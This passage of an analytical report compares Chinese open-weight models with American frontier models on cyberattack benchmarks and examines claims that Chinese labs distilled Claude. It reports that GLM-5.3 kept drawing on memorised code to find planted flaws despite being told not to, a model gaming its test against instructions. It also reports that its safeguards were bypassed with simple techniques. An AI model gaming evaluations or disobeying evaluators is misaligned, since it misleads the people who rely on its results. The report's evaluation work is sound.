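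UK AISI gives more weight to the 70 tasks than to the network, because it has only a few such networks. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. It also warned that the comparison includes closed models only up to February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in security skills that it had measured, and its results did not show how soon an open-weight model would match them.

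Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The two institutes tested it before its weights were released and published the results on 23 July, a week after its launch (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never did. In a test on a simulated network, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

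The testers compared K3 with the strongest models available to them, with the makers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare abilities, though ordinary customers don't get those models without the safeguards. K3 also trailed some older models. In CAISI's July tests, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between the two reports, so small differences mean little, but K3 was probably behind where OpenAI had been in April.

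K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 points on ExploitBench and by six steps on the network. In one of its ten attempts it took over the whole network, which only a handful of closed models had done before. The best of those succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. The network has no defenders watching it, and the test does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so even a complete success shows only that a model could attack a small and poorly protected company.

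UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They based their estimate of K3's overall security ability on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model prevented them from running their full set of tests.

### GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's warning about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so GLM-5.3 roughly matched them. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0% but more than double GLM-5.2's score.

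Several outside tests supported this. CAISI's 17 September assessment found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet for security work. It estimated a lag of about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

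*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model on 100 tasks drawn at random from one of the company's internal benchmarks. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of its trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. On another measure, how often a model produced a working attack, AsiaOne reports 12% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Mythos Preview.

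If each model had one trial per task, the first result is four successes against six, a difference that chance could easily produce. GLM-5.3 had gained an ability that its predecessor entirely lacked, but the result does not show that it equalled Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and that gap agrees with CAISI's estimate.

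Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, argues in its report that GLM-5.3 is dangerous because its safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, which never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. That finding serves Anthropic's interests because it sells closed models. Anthropic gains less from admitting that a model anyone can download comes close to one it had thought too dangerous to release, although the admission strengthens the case for restricting open weights.

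In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar set.

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. A model that remembers the original code can find the planted flaw by spotting what has changed. Sometimes the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

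Closed models also rely on remembered code, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3's rank was undeserved. But it does mean that any test built on public software, including most tests of software repair, partly measures memory, even when the model has no internet access.

### Claims that held up

Independent tests largely supported DeepSeek's promise of low prices. On tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, UK AISI found that, at advertised prices, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full run on the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

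CAISI made a tougher cost comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Its overall price advantage was much smaller than the one it had over last year's best American model. DeepSeek's position on price had still improved since September 2025, when NIST found that an American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost.

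Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro as roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026, it scored 55 on the independent Artificial Analysis index, 3 points behind Opus 5.5 and 2 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Willison noted that no open-weight model had scored this highly against the frontier before. The result supports Moonshot's claim of parity with GPT-6 Astra more strongly than its claim of parity with Opus 5.5. Kimi's standing may not have lasted, since EconoTimes' December figures show a much larger deficit.

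In August, Alibaba's small model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the same index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many parameters. The Qwen model can run on a well-equipped laptop. Willison called it "truly astonishing", though he also found that by default it reasons far longer than necessary.

### Where the gap was small and where it was large

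Outside tests nearly always supported followers' claims to be ahead of other followers. CAISI found that K2 Thinking and V4 Pro were each the most capable Chinese model it had tested at the time, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model. Followers' claims to have matched the leaders held up in science and competition mathematics, but not in private programming tasks, abstract puzzles, research-level mathematics or, until GLM-5.3, the later stages of a cyberattack.

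The followers may lack some general ability that familiar exams don't measure, or they may be behind wherever they haven't yet concentrated their training. GLM-5.3's results support the second explanation, at least for security. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its score on ExploitBench more than doubled through further training alone. Accounts differ on how deliberate the improvement was. Axios reported that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, while KrASIA reported that Z.ai described the skills as "emergent", a by-product of broader reinforcement learning.

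GLM-5.3 improved on a public benchmark, which Z.ai might have trained for, and also went from no successes to a few on Anthropic's internal tasks, which Z.ai presumably had never seen. The second result suggests that the first did not come only from training for the benchmark. At least in this field, a gap that looked like a basic weakness in June had become a lag of about four months by September.

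## What is known about training on the leaders' outputs

Anthropic offers another explanation for GLM-5.3's rapid progress in computer security. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), before GLM-5.3's release Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and had another American lab's best model solve them. Z.ai used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic says Z.ai had first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because that model's security safeguards spoiled the results.

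American companies and officials have accused follower labs of this kind of distillation since January 2025. A company can count the requests its model receives, but it has to infer who sent them. It knows least about what the sender did with the answers, because the training happens on someone else's computers.

### OpenAI's charge and DeepSeek's answer

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed someone extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid developer interface, but none of this evidence was made public.

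OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that OpenAI thought DeepSeek had done this throughout the previous year while preparing its next big model. The original R1 was released before that year began, so anything DeepSeek did during it can't have helped to make R1.

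According to *Scientific American*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their September 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the base model was trained on web pages, some of which contain answers from OpenAI's models.

That denial is narrower than the accusation because it covers only the reasoning examples. DeepSeek could not simply have bought those, since OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. A lab could produce its own reasoning data and still use a rival's model for other things, such as writing style or grading, so DeepSeek's statement and part of OpenAI's could both be true.

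### What Anthropic counted

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By its count, MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, Moonshot for about a fifth, and DeepSeek, the lab most people associate with distillation, for less than 1%.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs reached it through resellers that run large networks of accounts. Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence. Details attached to the requests led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary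 customer use. None of the three labs had answered the allegations when TechInformed reported them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published much larger numbers, naming seven labs and giving counts for five of them. Anthropic has not said how many tokens Claude wrote per exchange, so the token estimates in the table below assume 2,000.

| Lab | Period | Exchanges (more than) | Estimated output tokens | What the lab wanted, according to Anthropic |
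|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | Reasoning, grading, safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 7 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 26 billion | Coding agents and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.8 billion | Coding sessions, grading |
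| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 46 billion | Reasoning |
| Z.ai | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 7 billion | Reasoning, grading and cleaning of data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 24 billion | Reasoning |

DeepSeek's daily average in July was almost six times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, since Anthropic had built new tools to spot such traffic in the meantime.

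DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples between R1's rounds of reinforcement learning, or about four billion tokens if each averaged about 5,000 tokens. By this estimate, DeepSeek's February traffic was less than a tenth the size of that set, Moonshot's was nearly twice its size, and Alibaba's summer traffic was about 75 times its size. Even Alibaba's total is only about 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3-Base, so text from Claude could have made up all of a lab's late-stage training data but very little of its pretraining data.

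The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange could easily be wrong by a factor of four or five. A coding agent sends a new request at every step, and the answer may be only a short command, while a full solution to a hard problem can run to 10,000 tokens or more. Moonshot's February traffic would be less than half the size of R1's set at 500 tokens per exchange, and DeepSeek's traffic would still be well under half the size of that set at 10,000.

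Not every exchange became a training example. R1's developers kept only correct answers, and other labs presumably discard a lot too. Anthropic says most of Z.ai's traffic was spent cleaning up reasoning that Z.ai had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant, for instance to build its training environments. But a few well-chosen exchanges can matter. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and a grade a few words long can steer reinforcement learning on a much longer answer. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it gives no figures.

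The dates rule out some connections between this traffic and particular models. DeepSeek's July exchanges came three months after V4 Pro's release, so they can only have helped later models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, so most of the traffic counted for June and July probably came too late for that model but in time for GLM-5.3. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges fall in the three months around K3's release on 16 July. Anthropic names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the Alibaba models it thinks benefited.

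### Customers who got Claude instead

Some of the exchanges began with the labs' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some requests to Claude without telling the customers, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. DeepSeek picked out people who used its models in coding programs such as Claude Code. Xiaomi also fed its users' saved conversations to Claude, but apparently did not pass Claude's answers back to those users.

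Anthropic found company secrets, live passwords and police records in the relayed requests. Relaying could also distort the labs' rankings, because someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service might have been testing Claude. Anthropic reports no such case. K3 ranked first in front-end coding before anyone outside Moonshot could download it and run it themselves, but it scored higher there than every Claude model, so answers from Claude Opus would have lowered its score.

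All these findings rest on logs that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and uses the findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It says other companies corroborated some of its attributions. The counts are probably reliable, since Anthropic would gain little from inventing traffic on its own service, and the attributions are detailed enough that a wrong one would embarrass the company. The claims about how much the labs' models improved are much weaker, because Anthropic can't see those models being trained.

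Google has also reported distillation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, fewer than even DeepSeek's February total with Claude.

### The claim that Kimi K3 copied Fable

By the time K3 appeared, the US government had taken up the companies' complaints. In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he argued abilities gained this way might not last, because the leaders would get better at detecting and blocking the copying.

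Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, six days after K3's release, writing on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He did not say what the information was or how much data Moonshot had taken. Fable 5 had been available for a total of less than three weeks before K3 came out.

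Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before, as Quartz (2026) reported. He then wrote that the government might also put Chinese labs on the Entity List, which would restrict what American companies may sell to them.

Moonshot denied the accusation. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers quickly pointed out that the White House had offered no evidence, and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations. New designs such as Kimi Delta Attention are evidence against K3 being merely a copy, but they are little evidence of what it was trained on, since a lab can invent an architecture and still train it on another model's answers.

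China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the short time between American and Chinese releases and to China's success in front-end coding. The ministry offered no more data than the White House had.

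On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI put the claim about Fable into a formal document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They state that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3 and used data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2. They accuse six Chinese labs in total and call distillation the core of those labs' development. The six labs did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

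The agencies list the American models that each lab used, and some of the lists contain obvious problems. The agencies name twelve models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1, including GPT-5, which appeared more than six months later. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they refer to R1 as the model released in early 2025. The list for Moonshot has 18 entries. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same model, and another is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away for others to build on. These mistakes make it harder to accept the claim about Fable on the agencies' word, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

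Anthropic's September findings, published two days later, support only part of the government's case. The 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot, many of them aimed at Claude's reasoning, make it likely that Moonshot used Claude's outputs in some of its training around the time of K3. The thousands of accounts also fit Kratsios's description of a system for avoiding detection. But Anthropic writes that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and it describes only Z.ai as targeting that model. The vast majority of the requests that Moonshot relayed in the ten-day sample went to Opus.

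The government may have other sources, such as intelligence reports or the records of cloud companies that resell Claude. Anthropic may also have left out part of what it knows. Still, a Chinese rival copying Anthropic's best public model would have been the most striking case in its report, so Anthropic had a strong reason to include it. The claim that Moonshot used Claude is well supported, but the claim that it used Fable in particular rests on statements by American officials.

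The public evidence had changed little by early December. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), from late October, notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had measured distillation's overall role in China's AI industry.

### Looking for traces in a model's writing

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, but they can examine what a suspected model writes. The crudest test is to ask the model to identify itself. A model trained on many ChatGPT conversations may answer that it is ChatGPT.

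*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made this test more systematic. The researchers used prompts designed to get past the identity that a developer had trained into its model, and counted the answers that contradicted that identity. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most such answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from ByteDance gave almost none. The researchers also used an AI model to rate how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's.

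Other researchers train a classifier, a program that learns to recognise each model's habits of wording and layout. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained one on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The classifier correctly identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between models was in their choice of words and remained after another model rewrote or translated the text.

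Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) of Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI text, used the same idea to look for distillation. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, they trained classifiers on text from four model families, not including DeepSeek's, and tested them on text from R1. The classifiers attributed 74.2% of it to OpenAI. They could also assign text to none of the four families, as they did with 99.3% of the text from Microsoft's Phi-4.

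Together, these results suggest that DeepSeek's models wrote much like OpenAI's in early 2025, though not identically. One classifier easily distinguished DeepSeek's text from ChatGPT's, while the other attributed most of R1's text to an OpenAI model. Both results are possible because a classifier trained on DeepSeek's writing can learn small differences, while one trained without it will match the text to the closest style in its training data.

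The resemblance doesn't show how it came about. By 2024 the web held a lot of text written by ChatGPT, including whole conversations that people had posted, so any lab that collects web pages will train on some of it. DeepSeek gave the referees this explanation, and one of Lee and colleagues' findings fits it. Base models, which have mostly just been trained to predict text, looked more distilled than the finished assistants built from them. If the influence had come mainly from answers bought for the last stages of training, one might expect the opposite. However, the finished assistants have also been trained to give their own names, which would hide some of the evidence.

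A style test is therefore most useful as a reason to investigate further. It can't distinguish a lab that sent millions of prompts to a rival from one that downloaded similar text from a public forum. A careful distiller can also remove the teacher's name and rewrite its answers. These three studies date from 2025, so they cover the period of R1 and V3 and provide no evidence on whether K3 learned from Fable.

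A watermark would give much stronger evidence. A lab can make its model favour certain words according to a secret rule, so lightly that readers don't notice. A model trained on enough of that text will pick up a weak form of the same preference, and the lab can test for it. A match with a model as new as Fable 5 could hardly come from ordinary web pages. Bessent mentioned watermarks during the dispute over K3, but the government has not published a result that others could check.

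The security agencies recommend a related defence, in which a lab slightly alters its answers to anyone it suspects of distilling. The Next Web objected that the lab would sometimes suspect an ordinary customer, who would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### American companies that build on Chinese models

China's commerce ministry was right that American companies also borrow from Chinese models. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early post-training data. This is distillation by the usual definition. The maker of the coding tool Cursor went further and has acknowledged building one of its main products on K2.5 itself, according to Fortune (2026).

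The two American companies had permission, since Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to use. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train a competing model, and the accounts it attributes to Chinese labs used false identities and stolen payment details. The American labs have a weaker case against the copying itself. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and news organisations are suing these labs for training on copyrighted work without permission.

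## How much of the leads imitation explains

Anthropic can tell from its logs that a lab sent Claude millions of requests, but not how good the lab's model would have been without Claude's answers. The best way to find out would be to train the same model twice, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek made a small-scale comparison of this kind, with R1 as the stronger model. They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, much as they had trained R1-Zero, and it solved 47.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME. They trained another copy only to imitate R1's outputs, which takes far less computing power, and it solved 72.6%.

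Distillation can therefore be very powerful when the teacher is much better than the student. R1 was about twenty times as large as that Qwen model. A lab whose model is already close to Claude's level has less to gain from Claude's answers. Moonshot could measure the effect on Kimi K3 by repeating the late stages of training without those answers. Outsiders have only K3's weights, not its training data, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

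### Signs of imitation

One sign of imitation is that K3 seems to lag less in post-training than in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate thezvi reports, looked at how well K3 does mathematics without writing out any reasoning, which depends mostly on what a model learned in pretraining. Greenblatt put K3's pretraining about halfway between that of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and K3 roughly eight months behind. thezvi thinks its post-training was closer to the frontier, at least partly because of distillation.

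Distillation would produce that pattern, since a few billion tokens of Claude's answers can fill a post-training set but hardly matter among the trillions used in pretraining. But a shortage of chips would produce it too, because clever methods can make up for missing hardware more easily in post-training than in pretraining. The single-pass test may also favour models that do more computation per token. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. One commenter on thezvi's essay guessed that Claude Opus uses 650 billion, though another questioned the figure.

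K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench, a computer security test, which may be another sign of imitation. As The Decoder explains, Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of such help. K3 could have learned programming and agent work from Claude without learning to write exploits. The government testers switched off the American models' filters, so they measured skills that a distiller could hardly have learned from Claude's answers.

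Moonshot may also have left security tasks out of K3's training. One commentator quoted by thezvi explains GLM-5.2's weakness this way, and the explanation fits GLM-5.3's large gains from further training of the same base model. Another thinks open-weight models are still worse at reasoning in general. The evidence of K3's weakness is also mixed. One security researcher found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his tests, but it scored about level with GPT-5.5 on a private benchmark.

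K3's biology results count against the argument from refusals. Fable 5 refused most of the requests in GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgment in computational biology, so a model that depended on Fable's answers should do badly there. But K3 beat both Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, according to thezvi. K3 could have learned some biology from Opus, though that wouldn't explain why it scored higher than Opus.

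Followers' results also drop on unfamiliar tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on held-out tests than on public ones, and K3 did far worse than the best American models on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Imitation could be the cause if the follower's model learned what good solutions look like but not how to find new ones. Tuning a model to public tests would have the same effect, and Ji and Pedone report that some people on social media alleged that K3 and other Chinese models were tuned this way. A lack of computing power should also hurt results most on the hardest problems. These results are therefore good evidence that public scores overstate the followers' abilities, but weak evidence of distillation.

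### Models that call themselves Claude

After K3's release, users reported that it sometimes introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, tested this. On 17 July, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs when given no instructions about its identity. By 20 July it had stopped, apparently because Moonshot changed something on its servers.

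The experimenters then told K3, GLM-5.2 and five other models that they were Claude, to see whether this changed their behaviour. They counted how often the models showed a few of Claude's habits, such as opening an honest answer with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you".

| Share of answers with each habit | "With you" opening | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Long dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
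| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM-5.2, told it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi K3, told it is Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

GLM-5.2 had evidently learned something about Claude's style but exaggerated it. It used the phrase "I appreciate" in 61% of answers, while the real Claude almost never did in these tests. This looks more like a stereotype picked up from many sources than a close copy. GLM-5.2 also answered politically sensitive questions about China without censorship 85% of the time when told it was Claude, and 17% otherwise. Telling it that its developer was a Western lab had much of the same effect, so most of this change probably wasn't specific to Claude.

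K3 hardly changed when told it was Claude. It used the "with you" opening about an eighth as often as Sonnet did, and its punctuation was like GPT-5.2's. In a separate study that the experimenters cite, Greenblatt found that K3 phrased its values much as Claude does but reasoned in a style closer to OpenAI's models. If Claude's answers made up a large part of K3's post-training data, Moonshot must have rewritten them or mixed them with a lot of other text.

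The experimenters say their results don't prove distillation. The web is full of text by and about Claude, and K3 may have learned from that instead. On 17 July, K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service, and Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, so some of the answers that named Claude as their source may have come from Claude.

### Whether Moonshot had time to copy Fable

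The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 in particular. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the accusation as part of a new approach to Chinese AI companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates of the model's suspension and return.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for everyone |
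| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 |

Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that nobody could collect that much data, train a model on it and release the model within two weeks of 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

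Hancock is right that Moonshot couldn't have built K3 from Fable. K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, so Moonshot had probably finished most of the pretraining before Fable existed. The two weeks in July left little time even for late-stage training, because Moonshot also had to test the finished model and prepare the launch.

But Hancock left out the three days in June. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot had more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, an average of 250,000 a day. Three days at that rate would have produced 750,000 exchanges, close to the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in the main imitation stage of R1's training. Moonshot would then have had over a month to train on them. It could also have used Fable to grade K3's answers, which needs less data. So Moonshot had time to use Fable to improve K3 at the end of its training, though the calculation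 doesn't show that it did. Most of the Moonshot requests that Anthropic traced in a ten-day sample went to Opus rather than Fable.

The timeline is even less informative about distillation from Claude in general. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about eight months before K3, and by February it had counted 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot. Greenblatt found a possible trace of such distillation. When he supplied the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue, it generated "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" as its own name, which is the identifier developers use to request Opus 4.5.

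Claude models never use the identifier to describe themselves, so K3 can't have learned it from ordinary answers about Claude's identity. Anthropic's developer interface attaches the identifier to every answer, so a lab that saved complete records of its exchanges would have saved it too. Many programmers also include it in code they publish. K3's knowledge of the identifier is therefore consistent with distillation from Opus 4.5, but K3 could have picked it up from public code.

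### K3's size and engineering

Lambert makes the strongest case against distillation as the main cause. He wrote in Interconnects that it contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", since Moonshot's K3 improved on its predecessor in so many other ways. In a podcast quoted by SiliconANGLE, he added that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and as labs rely more on reinforcement learning. He argued that if copying answers were enough, everyone could catch up with GLM or K3 by training on their outputs, and that nobody has.

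Thinking Machines, the American lab that distilled Kimi K2.5, offers a weak test of that claim. Lambert considers its first model, Inkling, strong but not at K3's level. The test is weak because the lab used Kimi for only part of its data and K2.5 was an older model. Still, the case shows that a well-funded lab can distill from a good model and fall well short of the best.

Lambert was referring to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates finished answers. The labs that Anthropic accused also used Claude as a grader, which makes distillation part of reinforcement learning. The shift to reinforcement learning therefore reduces the value of Claude's answers more than that of its grades.

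Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 ranked above every available Claude model in front-end coding, which imitation alone would rarely achieve. But Lambert points out that a student model can outperform its teacher. If the teacher solves a task half the time and the lab keeps only the correct solutions, the student learns from better answers than the teacher normally gives. K3's first place shows that Moonshot added something of its own, which could be anything from a new training method to careful selection of another model's outputs.

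Much of K3's improvement may come from its size. thezvi thinks K3's benchmark scores are somewhat inflated, but that it may otherwise be about as good as one would expect from a 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi model. scaling01 makes a similar point about K3's wins over Claude Opus 4.8. The head of Cursor has said that Opus and GPT models are similar in size to his company's 1.5-trillion-parameter model. If he meant Opus 4.8, K3 is nearly twice as large, so its wins on some tests are hardly surprising.

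Moonshot may also have had more computing power for training than its total suggests. Lambert writes that Chinese labs had fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training. He had also heard that they were getting around export controls. The Decoder reports that Kratsios, who made the White House's charge about Fable, also accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. If that is true, hardware explains some of the progress that would otherwise be attributed to distillation.

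### Distillation and the wider flow of ideas

Distillation and fast following are both forms of diffusion, the spread of knowledge from leaders to followers.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a simple model of it to study how long a leader could safely pause. Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower. The follower advances at speed a through its own research and gains a further dG from diffusion, where d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Its total speed is

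a + dG

A follower far behind has a lot to learn from the leader, but diffusion slows as the gap closes. Let u = dG/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/d months. If the follower had been keeping pace before that, its lag in months was G/(a + dG). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

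With no diffusion, u approaches 0 and the ratio approaches 1, so a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. A follower that relies more on the leader takes longer to close the last part of the gap on its own.

Suppose a follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The ratio of catch-up time to lag is then 2, which gives u of about 3.9, since 4.9 × ln(4.9) / 3.9 is almost exactly 2. Diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress. If the leader had been gaining one point a month, the gap would be six points. The follower would close about four of them in the first six months and the other two in the next six.

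The 80% figure depends on an assumed catch-up time of 12 months. No leading lab has ever stopped and waited, so nobody has seen how long a follower would take to catch up. Gan took both the 12 months and a lag of four to eight months from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and describes the resulting share as implied by the model and not directly measured. With the same catch-up time, diffusion's share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

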